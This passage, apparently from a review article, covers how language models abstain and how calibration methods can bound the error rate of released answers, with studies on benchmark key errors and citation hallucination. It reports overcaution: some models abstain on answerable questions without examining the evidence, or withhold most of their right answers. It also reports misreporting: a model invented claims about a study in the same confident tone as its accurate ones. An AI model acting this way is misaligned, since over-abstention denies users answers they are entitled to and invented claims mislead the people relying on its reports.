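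GPT-5 mini also responded oddly to the size of the payoffs. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 to 100 left coverage at about 69% and selective risk at about 42%, although the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. Increasing the reward for abstaining, from 0.4 to 40, had more effect. The model should then have abstained every time, since a correct answer earned only 1, but the published rates imply that it still answered about 43% of the questions. Stating the payoffs can therefore make the model more cautious, but a hospital couldn't rely on them to set a confidence threshold.

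### A reward with three levels

Reinforcement learning had clearer success in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which rewarded a right answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. The training compares several responses to the same question. If one response is wrong and another abstains, a reward that only separates right from wrong gives both −1, so the model learns no preference between them. The three-level reward favours the abstention.

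The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. They also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. The last two columns show scores with penalties of 1 and 3 for each wrong answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | −58.2 |
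| Abstention earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| Abstention earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| Abstention earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most accurate model and nearly eliminated abstention, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument. The three-level reward produced 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but this depends on their score, which deducts 1 point for a wrong answer. With a deduction of 3 points, the version that earned +0.5 for abstaining scores higher. This is expected, because that version's reward favours answering only above 75% confidence, which is also the break-even point when a wrong answer loses 3 points.

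The training carried over to other questions better than Terven and colleagues' selector did, though not everywhere. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, the same model's net score rose from −60.5 to −0.9. It had learned to avoid most of its errors but still scored slightly lower than a model that never answers.

### Questions that nobody should answer

All these tests use questions that have an answer. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, also covers questions with missing information or false premises, where abstention is the right response. Its title states a main finding, that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. A language model decides whether each response counts as an abstention, according to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), which reprints the grading prompts. The grader's prompt also includes whether the tested model should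 have abstained, which could bias borderline decisions.

Later tests partly support that finding. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models instructions that a robot could not or should not carry out as stated, and found that more reasoning effort made the GPT-5.4 models abstain less. But some of the newest models now abstain often, and the difficulty is whether they abstain on the right questions.

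*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, with and without the right option. With the right option present, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for Astra. Replacing the right option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a right answer was available.

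Models can also abstain without doing the work needed to answer. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models use tools to answer questions about satellite images. GPT-6 Astra correctly abstained in all 36 runs on questions with too little evidence. It also abstained in 39% of runs on recognition questions that did have an answer, and in 95% of those abstentions it had not looked at an image. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 35 of 36 runs on the questions with too little evidence, but in only 4.6% of runs on the recognition questions.

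*FinCutBench* (2026) measures what a model gives up when it abstains. It tested five models on 1,800 four-option questions about finance from January to September 2026, three times each, with and without an "I don't know" option. GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right when it had to choose. With the extra option, it abstained 96.4% of the time and got 98.4% of its remaining answers right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 41.7% right when it had to choose. With the extra option, it abstained 87.4% of the time and got 75.6% of its remaining answers right. Sol had abstained on only 0.2% of the answerable Arctic questions, so a model's abstention rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another.

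### Errors avoided and answers lost

For each method, the last column of the table divides the number of right released answers by the number of wrong ones. The released answers earn points overall as long as the penalty per mistake is below this ratio. The methods were tested on different models and questions, so the table can't be used to rank them.

| Method and test | Coverage, before → after | Selective risk, before → after | Break-even penalty |
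|---|---|---|---|
| I-CALM, GPT-5 mini on PopQA | 97% → 56% | 53% → 36% | 1.8 |
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG | 92% → 76% | 47% → 26% | 2.9 |
| Agreement check, GPT-5 on SimpleQA | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% | 3.0 |
| Selector, Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA | 79% → 31% | 43% → 14.5% | 5.9 |
| Agreement check, Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% | 6.8 |
| "I don't know" option, GPT-6 Astra on FinCutBench | 100% → 3.6% | 46% → 1.6% | about 60 |

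TruthRL lost the least coverage, partly because training also made the model more accurate. The agreement check on GPT-5 removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions, a good result for a method that needs no training. Astra withheld about 50 right answers to avoid 46 wrong ones, which is a poor trade-off unless mistakes do serious harm.

If a wrong answer loses 19 times as many points as a right answer earns, only Astra's answers are worth releasing. Releasing them would gain about 2.4 points per 100 questions and leave 96 of those questions to a specialist. This small gain is estimated from only 194 released answers, about three of them wrong, and some of the 194 are repeated answers to the same question.

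## How strong a claim a test set can support

Suppose a hospital will accept an error rate of at most 1% among the answers a system releases. GPT-6 Astra released 194 answers on FinCutBench, and about three of them (1.6%) were wrong. With so few answers, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. Even if all 194 answers had been correct, they would have been too few to support a claim that the error rate is at most 1%.

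### How many answers without an error

If each released answer is wrong with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no error in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would get through 194 answers without an error 14% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the hospital needs enough answers to bring that chance down to 5%:

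0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a test set needs 299 released answers, all of them right. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995, again all right. The number needed is roughly 3/r, where r is the error limit, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3.

If the test turns up one error, the chance of at most one error has to fall to 5%:

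0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which takes 473 answers. Two errors take 628. The hospital has to settle the size of the test in advance. If it tests 299 answers, finds one error and then continues to 473, a system with a 1% error rate gets a second chance, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Only released answers count towards these totals. Collecting 299 of them requires about 500 questions at 60% coverage, and would require about 8,300 at Astra's 3.6%.

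A system whose error rate is below the limit can still fail the test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would give 299 answers without an error only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. A developer who expects a few errors should plan a larger test that allows for them.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

These figures apply when developers fix the release threshold before the test. In practice, they choose it using labelled questions, and the threshold that looks best on those questions does so partly by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a procedure that accounts for this.

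The developer runs the model on a calibration set and records a risk score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. For each of K thresholds, listed in advance, the developer counts the released answers, n, and the wrong ones among them, k, then uses these counts to compute an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate that is still plausible. The developer picks the threshold that releases the most answers among those whose bound is no higher than the target. If no threshold qualifies, the target cannot be met with this model, score and calibration set.

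The bound can take two forms. Write γ for the accepted chance that the true rate lies above the bound. Hoeffding's bound is

k/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n).

Hoeffding's bound is simple but very cautious at low error rates. With γ = 0.05 (95% confidence) and no errors, it takes 14,979 released answers to bound the error rate at 1%. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have probability γ. With no errors, it is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = γ, so 299 answers are enough for the same 1% bound.

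Trying several thresholds gives an unsafe one several chances to look safe. The theorem of Dong and Shinnou therefore uses γ = 0.05/K for each threshold, so that the chances of a mistake add up to at most 5%. Here is an invented calibration set of 2,000 questions with four thresholds, which makes the corrected γ 0.0125:

| Threshold on confidence | Released | Wrong | Observed error | Bound, γ = 0.05 | Bound, γ = 0.0125 |
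|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0.50% | 0.73% |
| 0.97 | 900 | 3 | 0.33% | 0.86% | 1.08% |
| 0.95 | 1,200 | 12 | 1.00% | 1.61% | 1.86% |
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 45 | 3.00% | 3.83% | 4.14% |

Someone who looked only at the observed errors would choose 0.95. With the corrected bound, only 0.99 meets the 1% target, and the system releases 30% of its answers.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a less conservative correction for testing several thresholds. The developer tests each threshold at the full γ of 0.05, starting with the strictest and moving to looser ones in a fixed order, and stops at the first failure. In the table, 0.99 and 0.97 pass and 0.95 fails, so the system uses 0.97 and releases 45% of answers. This is sound because an unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens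 at most 5% of the time. If the first threshold is so strict that it releases fewer than 299 calibration answers, it cannot pass at 1% and the search ends there.

Dong and Shinnou report that they used such a sequence in their experiments instead of dividing γ by K. But their theorem doesn't cover their published algorithm, which continues after a failure and takes its thresholds from the calibration scores instead of listing them in advance.

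The experiments used seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy as the score, and 100 random splits into calibration and test questions. On TriviaQA with a 5% target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, Qwen2.5-14B released 62% of its answers on average, and 4.0% of those were wrong. With Hoeffding's bound, no threshold was acceptable in any of the 100 splits.

A threshold that passes calibration can still miss its error target. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, the weak model Vicuna-13B had no acceptable threshold at the 5% target in 86 of 100 splits. In the other 14, it released about 4% of its answers, and 5.5% of those were wrong on average. When a target is barely out of reach, the calibration sets that pass tend to do so by chance. The guarantee covers all calibration sets together and counts "no threshold" as a success, so it gives no separate assurance about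 the sets that pass. The study tried no target below 5%, so it is unclear how these models would do at 1%.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some methods give a weaker guarantee, which limits only the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives such a guarantee and notes that the error rate at the threshold from one particular calibration set can still exceed the target. This limitation matters for a hospital, which will usually calibrate only once.

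*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a guarantee about the average can fail. The paper examines an earlier method, LEC, which keeps a running total over the released calibration answers. With a target of α, each right answer lowers the total by α and each wrong one raises it by 1 − α. LEC picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or less. As the threshold loosens, the total can rise above −1 and later drop back by luck, so LEC can pick a threshold that qualifies only by luck. For an invented population with four levels of uncertainty and 25 calibration answers, an exact calculation gives an error rate of 20.8% among released answers against a target of 20%, a small excess but enough to disprove the guarantee.

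Their remedy starts from a threshold that separate data have already shown to be safe with room to spare. They call it an anchor and measure the room by

η = coverage × (α − error rate at the anchor).

The final threshold may go past the anchor by at most about Nη/(1 − α) calibration answers, where N is the number of questions. Suppose the anchor releases 50% of answers, 10% of those are wrong, and the target error rate is 20%. Then η is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.05, and with N = 1,000 the threshold may go 62 answers past the anchor. Even if all 62 are wrong, the anchor's margin below the target covers the added errors.

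The table shows the share of answers released and the share of those that were wrong, at a target of 20%.

| Model and questions | LEC | Anchor alone | Anchor with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, CommonsenseQA | 100%, 16.0% | 67%, 5.4% | 78%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 64%, 20.2% | 37%, 9.9% | 39%, 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 35%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

On CommonsenseQA, the extension added about ten answers per 100 questions, and 23% of these were wrong. The overall error rate stayed well below 20% only because the anchor's answers were wrong much less often. A reader who receives one of the added answers faces a higher risk of error than the guarantee suggests.

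Wang and colleagues also ran Learn then Test, an earlier method that tests thresholds much as in the invented example and gives a guarantee for the threshold actually chosen. It released more answers than the extended anchor in 51 of 60 comparisons. For a hospital that calibrates once, Learn then Test therefore looks better both in its guarantee and in how many answers it releases.

### Which error rate the guarantee limits

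A limit on the error rate can apply to all questions or only to released answers. At 20% coverage, if 2% of all questions get a wrong released answer, then 10% of released answers are wrong. The guarantee in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* limits the rate over all questions, which a system can keep low just by releasing very few answers. A doctor reading a released answer needs to know the error rate among released answers.

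Conformal prediction, a technique from the late 1990s, gives another kind of guarantee by returning a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Each answer's score is one minus the probability that the model gives it. With 99 calibration questions, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score among their right answers. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains that answer with probability 90%.

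For a drug and a disease, the result might be the set "causes or treats", which reflects the uncertainty but may not help a pharmacist. Even if 90% of all sets contain the right answer, those with only one answer may be less reliable. Out of 1,000 sets, about 100 will lack the right answer. If 400 of the sets contain a single answer and all the misses are among them, about a quarter of the single answers are wrong.

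Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss, including the release of a wrong answer. Its original form requires a loss that can only move in one direction as the threshold loosens. The number of wrong answers released as a share of all questions meets this requirement, because releasing more answers can only add wrong ones. The error rate among released answers can rise or fall, so it needs the more careful methods above.

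### Targets that no threshold can meet

Before any of this, a developer can check whether a target is feasible at a useful coverage. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, α the target and c the coverage. Even if every withheld answer were wrong,

μ ≤ αc + (1 − c),

and rearranging gives the smallest share of questions that the system must withhold:

1 − c ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

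A system that is wrong 26% of the time has to withhold at least 25% of its answers to bring the error rate on the rest down to 1%. Withholding 25% is enough only if the system's risk score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so with a real score it will have to withhold more.

Kotte applied this to six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On the search questions of NQ-Open, five of the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so meeting a 10% error target would mean withholding at least 78% of the answers. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and strict target, Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51, and the best of the three bounds Kotte compared did so in 80. These are small models tested on hard extraction and question sets, and a stronger model with a lower error rate μ would do better.

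### When future questions differ from the test

All these guarantees assume that calibration questions and future ones are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. A random sample of a hospital's own questions roughly satisfies this if its patients, doctors and forms stay the same, but questions from a public exam do not.

Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the released answers still exceeded the target error rate, much as Terven and colleagues' selector lost points when it moved from trivia to search questions. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer failed as often at all seven adjustment speeds. A monitor given the correct answer to every question, including those where the model's answer was withheld, certified none of the 16.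 Such monitoring can therefore catch the problem, but someone has to keep labelling answers after launch.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that when the population of questions changes, the rate of wrong releases over all questions can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old population and the new. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. If 5% of the questions are of a new kind, the distance is at most 0.05, so a guaranteed rate of 1% could rise to 6%.

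A claim based on a test set can fail when the mix of questions changes, even if the kinds of question are familiar. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single threshold for all questions exceeded its risk target in 31% to 39% of trials once hard questions became more common. Separate thresholds for each group stayed at or near the target, but left more questions unanswered. In a related comparison, thresholds by domain and difficulty cut the share of questions answered from 85% to 48%.

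Even reordering the same questions can push a method's error rate above its target. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) arranged questions from the medical exam set MedQA and a school mathematics set into sixteen deliberately unfavourable streams, and tracked the error rate as the answers came in. Conformal risk control and Learn then Test each exceeded the target error rate in four streams, and abstained on every question in nine and ten streams respectively. The study's own method, designed to keep the error rate within the target at every point in a stream, never exceeded it but also abstained on every question in nine streams.

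An overall error rate can also hide a weak subgroup. Suppose 95% of released answers concern common conditions and have a 0.5% error rate, while 5% concern rare ones and have an 8% error rate. The overall rate is 0.875%, below the 1% limit. A test with 299 released answers would include about 15 on rare conditions, and there is a 29% chance that all 15 would be right. To support a 1% claim for rare conditions alone, the hospital needs 299 released answers about them. Unless it deliberately collects such cases, it would need almost 6,000 released answers in total.

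The system must also stay the same. Dong and Shinnou's theorem assumes a fixed model and a fixed way of generating answers, so calibration measured before a model update or a prompt change is evidence about a different system. Commercial providers can update their services without notice. For this reason, when Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on medical questions in *From Small to Large*, they recorded the exact model identifier and time of every request.

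### The same question sixteen times

A system with a low average error rate may still get a few questions wrong every time, and asking each question only once cannot show which ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked at this in *Humanity's First Exam* by running each of 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

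Their strictest measure is the chance that a model gets a whole family right when it answers all four questions four times each. For a question with c right answers in six tries, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C counts the possible selections. Six right answers give 1, five give 1/3 and four give 1/15. The family's score is the product over its four questions, so one slip in 24 tries lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

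The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single tries but averaged 86% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because an occasional error is more likely to appear in sixteen tries than in one. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The real figures are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. In an extreme case, Astra's chance of getting at least one of four tries right averaged 97.9% over the questions, and its chance of getting all four right averaged 97.5%. When Astra was wrong, it was nearly always wrong every time, so an agreement check would catch almost none of its errors. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions on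 which its answer varied.

The scores don't estimate everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test. Misread images also caused 73% of the wrong answers. On question families without images, the nine best models scored 83% to 97%. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody measured how consistent they were over sixteen tries.

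### Wrong answer keys

A strict test also needs an answer key that is more accurate than the system. If the key is wrong for 1% of the questions, the chance that a flawless system matches it on all 299 answers is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. The system would therefore fail a zero-error test about 95% of the time.

Many answer keys are worse than that. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite estimates that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong in ten common machine-learning test sets, and that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. In their own study, all twelve main models disagreed with the key on 107 of the 3,076 medical questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 107 questions and 445 others on which the four leading models disagreed. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 125 of them, about 4% of the whole test. Removing them did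 not change the models' ranking, but a key with that many doubtful entries cannot support a claim of 1%. No clinician confirmed these judgments, and the models may share a mistake.

A practising physician who reviewed samples from four medical question sets for *Medmarks* (2026) also found obvious defects. One dental question asked for the right blade angle, but its options were just the letters A, B, C and D, with no angles. Some MedQA questions referred to a photograph or summary that was missing.

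Answer keys that language models helped write need particular care. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can compute medical risk scores, such as bleeding risk, from a patient's notes. GPT-4 extracted the facts behind the benchmark's labels. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had a newer model recompute the scores several times without seeing the original labels. They estimate that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. On 50 cases picked for strong disagreement, physicians' own answers matched the recomputed label 74% of the time and the original label 20% of the time. Grading by the original labels understated the accuracy of current models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

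Errors can also spread from one test set to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from two popular sets, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, in later benchmarks built from them, so good results on several tests may not be independent evidence. It also found questions with no stable best answer, a problem similar to the ambiguous "Association" label in BioREDirect. Even elementary questions need extensive checking. In a quality review, Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of 251 question families because of ambiguity, wrong answer keys, grading problems or faulty variants.

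An automatic grader can mark a correct answer wrong even when the answer key is right. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six benchmarks. One grader had given no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6·P/18. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 supposed model errors to the grader or the benchmark. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 47% to 79%, mainly because removing questions cut the test from 202 to 116. The number of right answers fell from about 96 to about 91.

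On that test, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. An audit like this can show that a model is better than its score, but not that its error rate is low, because answers that happened to match a wrong answer key go unreviewed and still count as correct. To support a claimed error rate of 1%, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the answers that the grader accepted.

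The grader's strictness can matter as much as the calibration method. Dong and Shinnou accepted a TriviaQA answer if its wording was similar enough to the key, and three Qwen2.5 models were wrong between 9% and 16% of the time. Kotte required an exact match, and five models, including the same three, were wrong 44% of the time on average. Prompts and the choice of questions may explain some of this gap, but a guarantee limits errors only as the grader defines them.

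### Questions the model has seen before

A question that appeared in a model's training data isn't exchangeable with one that a patient will ask tomorrow. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for indirect signs that it included the test questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only the answer options of medical questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. Another model judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 27% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna on 26%.

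The models averaged 88.4% accuracy on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Memory may not be the cause, since an easy question may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct from its options. Even if memory explained the whole gap, it would add only about 2 points to the overall score of a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the test. That hardly matters for a score of 85%, but it is twice the hospital's entire allowance for errors. A model may also have seen questions that it fails to reconstruct.

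In the same study, average accuracy fell from 82% to 51% when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options and asked for a written answer. Some of this drop doesn't reflect the models' ability, because a question that asks which of the following is true makes little sense without the options. Still, a multiple-choice score cannot support a claim about free-text answers.

Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend keeping some questions private, adding new ones on a published schedule, and reporting scores separately for questions released after a model's training ended. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private. A hospital's simplest safeguard is a set of recent questions from its own work that have never been online.

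### What regulators ask for

Regulators tie the evidence they expect to how a system is used and how much harm a mistake could do. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI models that support regulatory decisions about drugs. A company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's role, called its context of use. It then rates the model's risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Suppose a model alone decides which patients can go home without monitoring after taking a drug with life-threatening side effects. That model rates high on both, so it needs stronger evidence than a model whose output staff confirm with another test. The draft doesn't cover a doctor who consults a chat model about a patient.

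The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so providers have to check which date now applies to their systems.

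Neither text sets a general limit on errors. The company or provider has to propose one and justify it by what happens to a patient when the answer is wrong.

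## Evidence from realistic work and from people who act on the answers

Most of the tests so far used short questions, and nobody acted on the answers. At work, a model often has to find its evidence among many files, and a person then decides whether to rely on the result. Either step can lead to an unsafe decision, even when the model has scored well on a test.

### Finding the answer among many files

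Suppose an analyst asks whether a fund may add to one of its positions. The answer requires the version of the fund's mandate in force on the day of the meeting, the clause that limits concentration, and the fund's current value in a month-end report. None of these documents mentions the others. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on 41 questions of this kind about an invented collection of financial and insurance documents. Each question was designed to need two to five linked look-ups.

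Every model answered each question three times with only the relevant files and three times with the whole collection. The models could search the files and run code. They had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of supporting files.

Accuracy fell for all six models, from 83–89% with only the relevant files to 68–81% with the whole collection. With the whole collection, the models also did worse on longer chains, getting 92–100% of the two-step questions right but only 38–71% of the five-step ones. The last three columns of the table cover only answers that a model gave with the whole collection and a confidence of at least 90, out of about 123 answers per model.

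| Model | Accuracy, relevant files | Accuracy, all files | Answers at 90 or above | Mean confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 85 | 93.1 | 91.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | 76 | 94.0 | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | 103 | 99.0 | 79.6% |
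| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | 101 | 97.4 | 78.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. When it had only the relevant files, it gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Because the confidence varied so little, a reader could learn almost nothing from it.

Stated confidence was more useful for some models in the table than for others, although Sánchez concludes that it cannot be trusted. Qwen was wrong on 26% of all its answers but on only 5 of the 76 it gave with a confidence of 90 or more. Releasing only those 76 would have given a coverage of 62% and a selective risk of 6.6%. A threshold of 90 would also have worked fairly well for GLM-5.3. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and Muse Spark, the same threshold would have released most answers, and about a fifth of those released would have been wrong.

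The study's published counts show that, with the whole collection, 18% of the answers given with a confidence of 80 or more were wrong (120 of 659). The average confidence of those 659 answers was about 95, so a reader who took it literally would expect about 5% to be wrong. The study also found that 72% of the wrong answers (120 of 167 with a usable confidence) had a confidence of 80 or more, but the 18% figure is the one a reader needs when judging whether to trust a confident answer.

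For GPT-5.6 Sol, running out of search budget predicted errors better than the model's confidence did. Each model had a limited search budget and had to answer with whatever it had found when the budget ran out. This happened in about 25 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 runs. It got 44% of those answers right, compared with 88% when it finished searching on its own. Across all 123 runs, whether the search ran out has an AUROC of about 0.71 as a risk score, while the model's confidence, grouped into the four published bands, has about 0.57. For Fable 5, confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.61 for whether the search ran out. Each model made only about 26 errors, so another set of questions could reverse either comparison, but a log of the search is easy to keep.

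### How firm the audit's numbers are

The automatic grader looked for the expected answer inside the model's response, and it mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Sánchez reviewed 84 of the graded answers without seeing which model had written them or how the grader had marked them, and also ruled on disputed questions. Two of the 41 questions were defective. For another, the answer key required a detail that the question didn't ask for. Only three of the six models included that detail, so the faulty key created a false difference between models.

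These corrections change the conclusions. Without the two defective questions, accuracy clearly fell for only two models, Qwen (by 13.7 points, 95% interval 1.7 to 25.6) and Gemini (by 17.9 points, 95% interval 7.7 to 29.1). Under a provisional regrading, the 72% drops to about 50%. The grader's usual mistake was to reject correct answers, so the models were probably less overconfident than the table suggests. But confident errors remained common under every grading Sánchez tried.

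The regrading also affects estimates of how many errors one company's model could catch by checking another's answers. The models' successes and failures across questions had an average correlation of 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the provisional one. Under both gradings, models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions.

Other limits are harder to fix. The study used synthetic documents and only 41 questions. Sánchez works for Toryx, which plans to test software that links answers to their sources, so the company has an interest in showing that models need such software. No one has independently replicated the study.

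### A source trace for each claim

Sánchez proposes replacing confidence with a "receipt" for each statement in an answer, which points to the exact place in a stored file that supports the statement. An ordinary citation is only the model's assertion that a source exists and supports the statement. A receipt has to lead to an unchanged version of a file that the reader can open, so that a third party can check it without access to the model.

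For the fund question, the answer "yes, up to 2% more" would come with pointers to the mandate, the clause and the month-end value. The analyst can check each in a minute or two, whereas a confidence of 98 gives them nothing to check.

The case for tracing each statement separately rests partly on an incident that occurred while the paper was being prepared. Sánchez used Fable 5 to help, and the model produced accurate tables from the result files but also invented three claims about the study, including one about what a script did, all in the same tone. A trace for the whole response could have cited the result files and looked sound, but tracing each claim would have found no source for the invented ones. This single incident doesn't show how often such errors occur.

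Traces can also fail to reveal errors. A pointer can lead to a real clause in a mandate that supports the statement, but the answer is still wrong if a later version replaced that clause. The trace doesn't show what the model missed. Checking traces also takes a person's time, which a risk score is supposed to save. The audit didn't measure how many errors readers would catch with traces, or how long they would need.

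### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's citations would pass such a check. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

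For the first three fields, an automatic judge splits each response into single claims, searches for the cited source and reads its text, including PDF files. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, is wrongly described or doesn't support the claim. For programming, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it uses a package, function or argument that doesn't exist. The table shows hallucination rates without and with web search.

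| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search helped a great deal on average, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions and Opus 4.5 on programming. On the research questions, search removed most of the false references, which fell from 28% to 6% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5. It removed a smaller share of the unsupported content, which fell from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5 but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differed because GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link, while Opus 4.5 relied more on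 encyclopedic pages.

A working link is weak evidence that the claim next to it is right. A lawyer who only confirms that a case exists would miss the more common failure, in which the case is real but the claim about it is wrong.

These percentages count a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination, so they are not error rates in the sense used for precise-answer questions. Without search, the models had to cite from memory. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with two human annotators on 97% of the references but on only 88% of the judgments about content. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgments. Both models in the table are about a year old.

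Long conversations add a risk that single-question tests can't detect. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first response reappeared in later ones. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the fields that required citations but fell in programming, perhaps because the follow-up questions there were narrower.

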